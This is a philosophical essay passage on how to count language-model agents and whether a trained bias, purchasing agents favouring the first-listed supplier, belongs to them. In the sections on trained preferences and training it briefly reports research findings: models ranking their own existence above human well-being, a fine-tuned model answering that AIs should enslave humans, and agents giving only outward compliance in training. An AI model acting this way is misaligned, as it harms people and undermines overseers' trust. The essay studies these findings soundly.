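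*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* disputes the comparison. Two doctors have different brains and different experiences, whereas every step of a chatbot conversation can use the same weights, with the text as their only input. In a fair parallel, the second doctor would have the first one's exact brain state and entire sensory history, and it would no longer be obvious that the patient had met somebody new.

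The reply has an awkward consequence for the purchasing agents. When they start work, all thousand have the same weights and, if we ignore details of the firms, the same text. If a matching brain and history are enough to make the second doctor the same doctor as the first, the thousand agents seem to be one agent until their records diverge. A defender of threads should therefore require that a history pass from one step to the next, and not just that two histories match, since twins who happened to keep identical diaries would still be two people.

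Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how the computation works. For each word it processes (strictly each token, which may be part of a word), a language model computes *keys*, which index what information is present, and *values*, which hold the information. The server stores both in a cache, and the computation for every later word draws on them. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, there are 8 such links per layer to each earlier position and 80 layers. After 100 earlier tokens, that makes

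8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

links, each carrying 128 numbers. A transcript contains none of this.

Some of what passes along these links resembles an intention. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line, which ended in "rabbit". They found that an internal representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line. Suppose someone switches to another model after the second line's first two words, "His hunger". The new model gets the words but can't use the old cache, because keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. It has to process the transcript again, and it may end the line with "habit" instead.

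For this reason Beckmann and Butlin prefer the *virtual instance*, one model running on one conversation, to the thread. If the conversation moves to another server with the same model, the new server can rebuild nearly identical internal states from the transcript, so the agent plausibly survives. If the model changes, the agent ends. Suppose a purchasing agent was halfway through an order on the Monday night of version (c). On Chalmers's view, the same agent finished the order on Tuesday with a new lean towards the first supplier. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, a different agent finished it, so Monday's agent never acquired the lean.

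Their argument depends on treating the internal states as something like mental states. For someone who judges minds by behaviour alone, a switch that doesn't disrupt the conversation may not end a mind.

### The character

Users often feel they are talking to a character, such as the patient assistant that appears in every new chat. Beckmann and Butlin think such characters, or personas, may deserve to be counted as agents, because they have the stable values and traits that models and conversations sometimes lack.

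There is some evidence that personas correspond to something inside the model. In a 2026 study, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. In one model, four directions of variation explained 70% of the differences among the roles. In all three, the main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

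In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious, and asked it ten times who it was. It answered "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the cached values for its earlier replies by about 15% along the direction of the ordinary assistant, leaving the transcript unchanged, and it answered "language model" all ten times. So a character seems to persist partly through stored traces of earlier replies, though they tested only one model and call the result preliminary.

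They derive two candidates. On the *instance-persona* view, an agent is a stretch of one conversation in which the character stays the same. Copying the conversation copies the agent, and a conversation in which the assistant turns into something else contains two agents in succession. But the second would start with full access to the first one's memories, which is a reason to say instead that one agent has changed its personality. People usually say this of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character altered after an iron rod went through his brain. The view also has difficulty with pauses. In another of their tests, the assistant's characteristic activity seemed to be absent while the model processed the user's words. If so, the agent exists only on and off, unless its readiness to resume is enough to keep it in existence.

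On the *model-persona* view, the agent is whatever mechanism in the model produces the character, wherever the model runs. If a user loses her account and later gets the same model to produce the same character, she is talking to the same agent. Copying creates no new agent, pausing leaves the character dormant, and there is nothing to merge because the copies were always one agent. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with the series *Pantheon*, in which a company runs many uploads of one engineer in parallel and wipes their memories each night. The uploads share his skills and temperament and know nothing of one another, yet viewers readily think of them all as him.

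But the copies share no memories, and two users can tell the same character incompatible things, so if the character were a single agent, it would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, except that the copies exist at the same time. *This Is So Claude!* raises a more basic objection, that researchers who can turn a trait such as flattery up or down have found a cause of behaviour, but not necessarily the limits of one mind. Likewise, if one mechanism produces the lean towards the first supplier in all thousand copies, it explains why they are alike, but we still don't know how many agents there are.

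### A case for counting none

Perhaps we shouldn't count agents until there is something stable to count. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, deny that agents built on language models are agents in the normal sense. They set four conditions that any agent must meet. An observer must be able to tell it from its surroundings and from other agents, it must remain the same while it runs, it must be recognisable from one run to another, and what it does and says must be mostly consistent.

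In their view, four features of language models undermine these conditions. The models are stateless, so they keep nothing from one call to the next. Their outputs involve chance. A slight change in wording can change an answer completely. Everything reaches them as text, including the description of who they are supposed to be. In the simplest case, a single question and answer with no memory, nothing in the text separates an agent from the model, the prompt or the situation the prompt describes. Adding a record of earlier exchanges helps, but the agent's persistence then depends on how somebody stores, shortens or edits that record.

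These are good reasons for caution, but they do not all apply equally to the supplier case. The weights keep no state between calls, but an agent with an intact record can continue from it. An agent whose choices vary by chance can still have a disposition, as the small but steady biases in the shopping experiments illustrate. The worry about telling one agent from another is hard to dismiss. A preference for the first supplier is among the purchasing agents' most stable traits, but they all share it, so only their records and the firms they serve distinguish them. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring the four properties before, during and after deployment, which suggests that they expect the properties to vary between systems rather than to be always absent.

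### Three judges and a group mind

The remaining candidate is the whole set of copies. A company or a court can hold a view and act on it, so perhaps a thousand copies can too. Starting from a puzzle about voting, Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that some groups are agents in their own right.

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable. Under the law, he is liable if and only if his negligence caused the harm and he owed the victim a duty of care. The judges vote as follows.

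| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he owe a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court can follow the votes on the conclusion and clear the defendant, but then its views contradict one another. Or it can follow the votes on the premises and hold him liable, although two of its three members think he isn't. With more premises, a group can even reject the conclusion unanimously. Pettit describes three workers who all vote against giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment, although a majority accepts each of the three premises that together would justify doing so.

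He calls this the discursive dilemma, because any group that gives reasons for its decisions may run into it. He and Christian List had already proved more generally that when propositions are logically connected in this way, no voting rule can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all voters alike and all propositions alike, and still guarantee complete and consistent group views.

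A group that wants to get anything done has to deal with the dilemma. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence and in September to spend more on everything else. People will ridicule it, even if each member's own views are consistent. So the party must sometimes decide based on its past commitments, even when most members would have decided otherwise.

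For Pettit, a group agent must have a common purpose and form judgements and intentions in pursuit of it. It must also hold those judgements, as a group and over time, to the standards of reason, even when that means departing from what its members think. He calls a group that does so an integrate and any other group an aggregate. The general public is an aggregate, so if a poll finds that it wants both lower taxes and higher spending, nobody can reproach it for inconsistency as they could a political party. An integrate doesn't require any force beyond its members, because their attitudes and their acceptance of the procedure for forming group judgements determine the group's attitudes.

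### Do identical copies form a group agent?

Suppose three purchasing agents, at the start of their work, are each asked whether the first supplier delivers on time, whether its prices are fair, and whether a firm should buy from it. The firm should buy if and only if the answers to the first two questions are both yes. The agents have the same weights and the same text, so apart from chance they will give the same three answers. If each agent's answers are consistent, the majority's are too, and the dilemma never arises. The copies seem to have, without effort, the unity that a court has to work to achieve.

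But this unity adds nothing to the individual agents. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of group beliefs was always shorthand for talk of members' beliefs. Saying that the working class opposes a law, for example, just means that most workers oppose it. Pettit answers that if this is all a group belief is, we have no reason to count the group as a further subject. We might as well count every subset whose members agree, and a thousand like-minded agents have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

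The unity also doesn't last. After a month, the first agent's record shows prompt deliveries and an outrageous bill, the second's shows fair bills and a late delivery, and the third's shows no problems. Their answers now match the three judges' votes. Two agents consider the supplier punctual, two consider it fair, and two would not buy from it. In a court, somebody would have to resolve this, but none of the purchasing agents notices, and each goes on ordering for its own firm. They also have no common purpose, since each aims to buy well for its own firm and some of the firms may be competitors.

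Pettit mentions another reason one might deny that something is an agent even though it behaves like one. Its apparent rationality might come from remote control or advance rigging rather than from its own organisation. He sets this worry aside for committees, whose judgements form in their own deliberations. The worry is more serious for copies of a model, which agree because the developer trained the weights before any of them started work.

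A procedure could change this. Suppose one firm has its twenty-five agents vote on each premise, draws the conclusion from the results and binds all of them to it, along with whatever they decided last month. That group has a fair claim to meet both conditions. Copying an agent would then add a voter, pausing one would remove a voter, and two such groups could merge by taking on each other's commitments. The shared board in version (d) is not enough, because agents can post recommendations on it without anything requiring the recommendations to fit together. (In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues look for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, a test that copies working closely on one job might pass together. Their concern is with the law, where the count affects who pays.)

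### Agency as a relation

All these candidates for the agent are systems, large or small. Timaite and Castelle instead hold that agency is a social relation, not a property of a single system.

The purchasing agents show why someone might think so. A line of text with a supplier's name and a quantity is an order only because a firm has authorised the software to buy, the supplier accepts such messages and a bank will pay. If the same model ran with the same prompt but a made-up supplier directory, nobody would have bought anything. If agency consists in relations like these, the number of running copies doesn't determine how many agents there are. For the suppliers, who have forty customers, there may be forty buyers.

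Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that a chatbot's character arises between the model and the user, as each forms expectations of the other, rather than inside any model. They compare it with two friends who play a queen and a bard in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. We can predict much of the game from what the queen and the bard want, but we don't need to credit them with minds, because the minds of the two players explain the game better. Keeling and Street argue that a conversation with a chatbot has no such simpler explanation, so the character plausibly has a mind of its own. Their account fits a long conversation better than it fits an agent buying office supplies. The purchasing agent deals mostly with a directory, which forms no expectations of anyone, so there may be no character in their sense.

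The best reply to the relational view separates what makes something an agent from what explains its choices. The mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built had no real sellers and no other agents to copy, yet the models favoured the top row. Relations may well determine whether an output counts as a purchase and whether anyone has to honour it, but they didn't determine which supplier the models chose in that shop. The claim in version (d) that agents influence one another also assumes that we can identify at least two agents.

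People wrote the training text and chose the rewards, so the preference has a social history, as a relationalist can answer. But a disposition with a social history can still be a property of the thing that now has it, as the inherited group loyalty is in Pettit's example.

### Counting the buyers

Applied to the thousand purchasing agents, the views give very different totals.

| What counts as an agent | How many there are | What the pattern is |
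|---|---|---|
| The model | One | One disposition, shown a thousand times |
| The machine | As many as there are servers in use | A disposition of each server, spread over many firms' orders |
| The thread | A thousand or more | A thousand similar dispositions |
| The character, across conversations | One | A trait of one character |
| The character, within a conversation | A thousand or more | A similar trait in each character |
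| The set of copies as a group | None, without a joint procedure | The sum of what the members do |
| A party to a social relation | Perhaps forty | A habit of each firm's buyer |

The number of threads depends on when the software starts a new record. If it starts one for every order, and each of the thousand buyers places one order on each of twenty working days, there are 20,000 threads by the end of the month. Birch's single forward passes would number in the millions, but the orders would look the same whichever count we used.

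What kind of event version (d) was also depends on the number of agents. If the model is the only agent, it was reading its own notes on the board. If there are a thousand agents, they influenced one another through the board, and a sociologist could study how the fashion spread.

Perhaps no single count is right for every purpose. Beckmann and Butlin take that possibility seriously, and cite Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, who argue that we can count language models at different levels in different contexts. There is a good case for counting threads or virtual instances when we ask whether a disposition responds to reasons, because reasons arrive in a particular thread or instance. If one firm's agent reads that the fifth supplier sells the same toner for less, its next order may change, while the other 999 agents will order as before. When the developer retrains the model, all thousand may change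 at once, including those whose records contain no reason to change.

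## Is a disposition that comes from shared training the agent's own?

In version (a) of the supplier story, a reward in training gave early options a slight edge, and a thousand purchasing agents now lean towards whichever supplier comes first. Someone who calls this lean the agents' own claims both that it is an intentional disposition, one that responds to the agent's reasons, and that a disposition can belong to an agent even though something outside the agent put it there. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a man who sneezes in bright sunlight has a disposition that is his but isn't intentional. A brainwashed recruit may have elaborate intentions that his family refuses to regard as his.

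### What would show that the lean is intentional?

One test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats attributing an aim to something as a way of predicting its behaviour. We say that a chess program wants to protect its queen because this helps us predict what it will do in positions we have never seen. For an interpretivist, the program has that aim if attributing it keeps predicting the program's behaviour in new cases and no simpler description predicts it as well.

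If a purchasing agent wants to buy from the first supplier on the list, it should pursue that end by different means in different circumstances. For example, it might wait a day if the first supplier ran out of toner, or choose a directory that never reshuffled if it could choose between directories. If instead it wants good value and takes a high place on the list as a sign of quality, it should stop favoring the first supplier once the directory states that the order is alphabetical. If both predictions fail, and the agent favors early suppliers wherever there is a list, then "early options get extra weight" predicts its purchases as well as any description of what it wants.

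The other test varies the reasons the agent is given. The fifth supplier's toner might cost 1% less than the first's, then 10% less, then half as much. An agent that switches more readily as the gap widens is responding to price. But this doesn't show that its lean toward the first supplier responds to reasons, because a lean of fixed strength would produce the same pattern. Testing the lean requires giving the agent a reason to disregard position and seeing whether the lean shrinks. When Allouah and colleagues told models to ignore position, the lean mostly didn't shrink, although the models readily took account of price. So an agent that responds to reasons in general can still have a tendency that doesn't respond to them.

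Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a measure of intention for agents whose choices involve chance. Let *P* be the probability that the agent's way of acting brings about some outcome, and let *P*ₘᵢₙ and *P*ₘₐₓ be the lowest and highest probabilities that any way of acting could have achieved. The intention quotient is

ρ = (P − Pₘᵢₙ) / (Pₘₐₓ − Pₘᵢₙ)

and the denominator shows how much was in the agent's power. A purchasing agent that is free to order from anyone could choose the first supplier always or never. If it does so 90% of the time, its quotient is 0.9. A sleepwalker who nearly always turned left at the bottom of the stairs would score just as high, so one number from one situation can't distinguish an aim from a habit. The thesis also generates counterfactual scenarios to test the agent in, which brings it closer to Dennett's test.

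Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, use "habit" in a more exact sense, following Gilbert Ryle's distinction between habits and skills. Someone who ties his shoelaces by habit does much the same thing every time, without attending to it. A skilled mountaineer watches for what might go wrong and adapts, and Ryle says she is still learning. The agent's tendency to favour the first supplier looks like a habit, since it repeats and doesn't change after a month of overpriced toner. The agent may still be skilled at other parts of the job, such as judging whether a late delivery matters. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether systems trained by reinforcement learning respond to reasons or merely optimise for reward, and they think the difference is probably one of degree.

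They also distinguish the *strength* of a disposition, how reliably it appears in the right conditions, from its *robustness*, how wide the range of those conditions is. A dog that always sits for its owner but never for anyone else has a strong disposition but not a robust one. Experiments on language models suggest that trained preferences are often strong, but that their robustness is uneven.

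### Do trained preferences form a system?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They then tried to fit each model's answers with a utility function. In their version, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x), so that

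P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where the left side is the probability of preferring *x* to *y*, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. When a single set of averages and variances predicts the choices well, the preferences amount to one ranking with some noise.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they become more capable. Some of these values were unintended. In some cases, for example, a model ranked its own existence above human well-being.

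The purchasing agents' lean would not show up in these results. The researchers wanted to know which outcomes the models favoured, so they presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. A pure preference for the first option would then look like indifference. A model can therefore have both an orderly ranking of outcomes and a lean that the ranking leaves out.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the ranking shows much. Philosophers have often pointed out that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and the harder question is whether the values carry over to new choices. Suppose an agent prefers a supplier that delivers in a week to one with cheaper paper. If it values quick delivery, it should still prefer the first supplier when that supplier delivers in two days instead.

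Ajayi and colleagues built 100 "ladders" on this principle. Each had seven versions of one statement, from the least to the most desirable, with a statement from the earlier study in the middle. They had each model choose between every version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per choice. For each pairing of a ladder with another statement, they checked whether the model ever chose the ladder's statement less often as it became more desirable. With reasoning off, the rate never fell in only 41.3% of pairings for GPT-5.4, 54.1% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and 25.3% for Nano, the smallest. With reasoning on, these figures rose to 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2%.

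One small dip anywhere on the ladder makes the whole curve fail, yet a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because its curve is flat. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret on their own, but comparisons between models are more useful. Mini did better than the full model in both modes, which undermines the claim that coherence simply grows with capability. Reasoning also improved the results, as one would expect if reasons play some part in these choices, although the extra computation could also just reduce noise.

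### Preferences that do not motivate

We usually assume that people will make an effort for what they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this assumption holds for language models. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences about religions, animal species, countries and policies. A ranking fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was sometimes near the top of the model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing what was at stake.

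The entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, entries won 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models had room to improve. The stated stakes did have some effect, since entries written for an openly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

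A model can rank one outcome above another without having anything like a desire that drives its work. The models may have had no reason to believe in the sponsor, but disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because the harmful causes had an effect in much the same setting. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes a similar complaint about an earlier experiment, in which the supposedly real choice was only hypothetical, and looks instead at which real tasks models choose. Preferences may also matter more for some kinds of behaviour than for others. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted whom they advised users to donate to and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

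Asking agents whether a disposition is their own is a poor way to find out. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, recent work finds that different models report nearly identical values, far more alike than those of different people, but often behave in ways that don't match what they report. A purchasing agent's statement that it chooses on price alone is therefore weak evidence of how it chooses toner.

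### How a trained trait spreads

A habit learned in one part of training can appear in unrelated contexts. OpenAI's goblins were a harmless example. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more harmful one when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the training did not have this broader effect.

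This control experiment bears on whether a trained disposition can be intentional. The code was the same in both cases, so a habit of writing bad code would have had the same effects in both. The cases differed in whether writing the code amounted to deceiving someone. Ascribing something like a bad character to the retrained model makes the change easier to predict, which meets Dennett's test. The lean in (a) might be equally far-reaching or confined to lists of suppliers. One could test this by looking for a preference for early options in unrelated tasks, such as reading job applications.

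Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats too. Cloud and colleagues reported that the transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, so a shared base model seems to matter.

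Later work has questioned how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the effect in those models.

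A list of numbers gives nobody a reason to like cats. But if the student's fondness for cats guides what it says in many situations, then a process without reasons can produce a disposition that behaves rather like a preference. The origin of a disposition doesn't show whether it is intentional, though some philosophers think the origin does show whether it is the agent's own.

### Ann, Beth and Professor Plum

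Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys it. Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, loves it, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since nothing relevant in their present psychology distinguishes them, autonomy must depend partly on how a person acquired her values.

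Beth lost values she already had, whereas the purchasing model lost none if training gave it its lean before it had any settled way of choosing suppliers. Another of Mele's cases, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), is closer. A goddess, Diana, assembles a human zygote atom by atom. She knows it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will deliberate sensibly and do something she wants done. Ernie has normal self-control, and nobody interferes with him after his creation. Many people still hesitate to hold him responsible for the action. But if they excuse him, it is hard to explain why they should blame anyone in a deterministic world, where earlier causes settle everyone's actions just as surely.

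Derk Pereboom reaches that conclusion through four cases in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each, Professor Plum murders Ms. White for selfish reasons. He can adjust his behaviour to reasons, and he endorses what he does. In the first case, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment by radio. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community drilled selfishness into him when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible, so he isn't responsible in the fourth either.

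Version (a) is most like Pereboom's second case, except that nobody intended the result. If his argument works, no purchasing agent deserves blame for its lean, but neither does a human buyer who favours the first supplier, so the argument gives no reason to treat machines differently. Although Pereboom denies that people *deserve* blame, he thinks we may still object to bad conduct in order to protect others and improve the offender. A firm could correct its purchasing agents for the same reasons.

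### Endorsement and control

Harry Frankfurt thinks that a desire's history doesn't affect whether it is the agent's own. He compares two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him to act, while the other is glad of it. Because the second man identifies with his craving, it is his own in a way that the first man's isn't. Frankfurt accepts that this holds even if somebody implanted both the craving and the approval, so he would consider the brainwashed Beth responsible for her new life.

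On this view, the lean belongs to a purchasing agent if the agent wants it to guide its orders. If asked, the agent would probably say that it wants to buy on price and delivery, which would make the lean alien to it, like the unwilling addict's craving. But as we saw, such statements are poor evidence of what an agent wants. Another problem is that the developer could perhaps make the lean the agent's own by training the agent to speak well of first suppliers. Frankfurt might accept this if the agent really approved of the lean and its approval affected what it did, but favorable statements alone would not be enough.

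John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that actually produced it is moderately responsive to reasons and is her own. A moderately responsive mechanism recognises reasons in a regular, understandable pattern and would act on a sufficient reason in at least some circumstances. To make the mechanism her own, she must see herself as the source of what she does and as a fair target for praise and blame, and she must base this view on suitable evidence. The evidence requirement is partly meant to rule out a view of herself that a manipulator has simply installed.

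Whether the lean passes the first condition depends on which mechanism we choose. The whole process of comparing suppliers recognises price differences and often acts on them, so it may well pass. The part that gives extra weight to early options is unaffected by price, so it fails. Fischer and Ravizza admit having no general method for deciding which mechanism counts. The second condition looks harder to meet. Children learn to see themselves as responsible over years of other people thanking and scolding them. A new purchasing agent has no such past, and whatever it says about its responsibilities comes from its training or instructions.

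### Does a programmed history rule out responsibility?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot might not be responsible even if it had consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, because engineers would have given it all these things. When philosophers say that robots lack a capacity needed for responsibility, engineers often promise to build it into the next generation, and Hakli and Mäkelä try to block this reply.

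Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's account of when a value or preference is authentically one's own. An attitude isn't authentic if it is compelled, and it is compelled only if the agent can't shed it or greatly weaken it and didn't arrange this itself. Mele extends the idea to agents who never had other values. If a devil created someone with attitudes he could never shed, those attitudes would be compelled even though the devil bypassed nothing. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. A robot that learns from experience still needs something to motivate its learning, such as a reward function to maximise. Programmers have to supply this and the robot can't shed it, so they conclude that the robot's responsibility for whatever follows from it is undermined. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2019) restates the argument.

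They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. He didn't choose his upbringing, but he could shed the values it gave him. They use this contrast to answer the objection that genes and parents program people too. They accept that outside causes may determine human character, and claim only that engineering is the wrong kind of cause.

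The argument fits a language model less well than it fits a robot that pursues a reward. The reward that produced the lean operated only during training, so the purchasing agents now at work receive no reward and may not want one. Their lean is a by-product of the reward and may differ from anything the programmers intended, as OpenAI found with its goblins. Whether the agents can shed the lean is also an open question. An agent can't alter its weights, but if it learned of the lean it could sort the list by price before reading it, much as an employer who knows that he favours good-looking applicants can ask for applications without photographs. Mele's definition requires only that the agent can greatly weaken the attitude.

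The distinction between engineering and upbringing is also open to challenge. Hakli and Mäkelä observe that for Mele compulsion need not come from an agent, which helps their argument in a case like (a), where nobody wanted the disposition. But if no manipulator is necessary, a small child's inborn fears and attachments may also count as compelled. They are in place before the child has any control over its mental life, and some can never be shed. To avoid excusing everyone, the argument has to rest on whether an agent can later revise what it received, and engineers can promise to supply that capacity. *Designing responsible agents* (2025) goes further, arguing that designed agents could be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility.

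Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about responsibility, the lean may still be the agent's own in the sense that it explains what the agent does. Mele doesn't deny that Beth's new values are hers in this sense. They are why she is in her office on Sunday, and no dean has to make her go. We can tell whether a social force moves the purchasing agents from what now operates in them, but to judge whether they deserve blame, we also need to know how it got there.

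### Would Pettit find the lean intelligible?

Pettit's treatment of inherited group loyalty suggests a way to count the agents' tendency to favour the first supplier as their own. Training might explain the tendency without overriding the agents' reasons, just as group selection would explain the loyalty without overriding the reasons of loyal members.

Pettit was writing about people, so we can only infer what his argument implies for trained systems. His reason for calling group loyalty intelligible seems to depend on how well we know people. We have all felt afraid of strangers or protective of friends and have seen others feel the same, so we know roughly what such feelings lead to, what calms them, and which other attitudes go with them. Nobody knows language models in this way. The oldest have existed for less than a decade, and their inner workings differ greatly from ours. If intelligibility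 depends on this kind of familiarity, we can't assume that their dispositions are intelligible in the way group loyalty is.

When an agent tends to choose the first acceptable supplier from a list of thirty, we may find its behaviour intelligible only because we attribute to it a motive it doesn't have. A human buyer who does this saves himself the trouble of reading the rest. But a language model takes in all thirty suppliers whether or not it chooses the first, and reading to the end doesn't bore it.

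One could reply that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so our knowledge of people should help us understand them. Often it does. Zhou and Ackerman found poorer work for a harmful cause, as an ordinary reader would expect, but they didn't find better work for a favourite cause, which she might also expect. Human psychology can therefore suggest hypotheses about trained systems, but each has to be tested. For the lean, the tests are again whether it serves some aim and whether it gives way to reasons. A lean that failed them would not be intelligible in Pettit's sense, but this wouldn't make it a social force, since it could still be a quirk in each agent, like the sneeze.

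### Training and upbringing

Talcott Parsons, a leading American sociologist of the mid-twentieth century, used the term "internalisation" for the process by which an outside demand becomes a person's own disposition. A child first shares her toys because her parents insist, and later because she thinks it fair. The norm is as social as before, but she now follows it because she wants to.

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, applies Parsons's theory to large societies of AI agents. He describes internalisation as the step by which governance rules become agents' dispositions, and he lists socialisation among the functions such a society needs. He judges that five leading frameworks for governing AI all omit socialisation. He also examines OpenClaw, an ecosystem in which individuals run agents that find one another through open registries, and finds no normative grounding there. If he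 is right, the agents' values come mostly from the companies that trained the models and very little from the society the agents have joined.

Training resembles upbringing in that both turn outside approval and disapproval into lasting dispositions, and both can leave behind habits that nobody intended. If the comparison held, the agents' shared disposition would be as much their own as table manners learned in childhood are an adult's.

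Children take part in their upbringing. They ask why, sulk, bargain and point out their parents' inconsistencies, and what they finally accept depends partly on these exchanges. Ryle contrasts drill, which imposes repetition, with training in his sense, which uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's judgement. Scoring a model's answers to make some of them more likely is much closer to drill. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI also train models on written principles, which a pupil could reason about, but the developer still decides which answers to reinforce.

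Upbringing also has to be repeated for each child, with different parents and different accidents, so children who learn the same norm learn it with different exceptions. Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out that an artificial system's abilities can be copied to another system all at once. A thousand purchasing agents therefore share even the accidents of their training, unlike a generation that grew up under the same customs. Human abilities also fade without practice, which keeps giving people chances to adjust them, while the agents' disposition stays in the weights however seldom anyone uses it.

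Ruan also acknowledges that Parsons assumed members of a society tend to fit into it, whereas agents that compete may learn to treat rules as obstacles to get around. Their good behaviour in training could then be only outward compliance. Parents face the same uncertainty about teenagers, but they can draw on their own experience of being teenagers.

The comparison with table manners is weakest if we count agents by threads or virtual instances. On that count, training ended before any of the purchasing agents existed, so none of them could have resisted it or can remember it. Their disposition is like an inborn temperament, and Pettit's inherited loyalty is a better model for it. A naturally impatient man didn't choose his impatience or learn it from anyone. We still say it is his, and we blame him mainly for what he does about it once he knows he has it.

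## Is a shared prompt or update part of the agent or a pressure on it?

Unlike an inborn temperament, a system prompt can be deleted in a minute. In version (b) of the supplier story, the prompt is the consultant's template, which includes a line telling the agent to stop at the first supplier that meets the requirements. A firm can delete that line without changing the model's weights. Concluding from this that the agents have no preference for the first supplier, and were only under the template's influence, assumes that the template lies outside the agent.

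### Where the agent ends

If the model is the agent, the template is one of the agent's circumstances, like the directory or the time of day. If the thread is the agent, the template is part of the agent, because it begins the record that each step passes to the next. Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance also seems to include the template, since it goes into the server's cache.

But the directory is cached too, so counting everything in the cache as part of the agent would mean including details such as the price of toner. A better reason to count the template as part of the agent is that it stays the same while the lists change. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of his memory, partly because he always has it with him and trusts what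 he reads in it. The template is just as constant, and the agent relies on it just as readily. But Otto wrote his own entries, whereas a consultant wrote the purchasing agents' instructions. A closer comparison would be a clerk whose employer rewrote his notebook overnight, and many people would hesitate to call the new entries his memories.

People also have good reasons to draw the agent's boundary in different places. A supplier who sells to one of these agents for a year never sees the template and has to deal with the model and template together. The consultant can try ten templates on one model in an afternoon, so he naturally thinks of the template as something he adds.

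### Triggers, masks and extrinsic dispositions

If the template is outside the agent, it can still affect how the agent's dispositions appear in its behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* opens with the example of a glass vase, which is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A knock triggers the fragility, and packing *masks* it. A vase full of foam may survive a fall, but it is as fragile as before and will probably break next time if someone takes the foam out.

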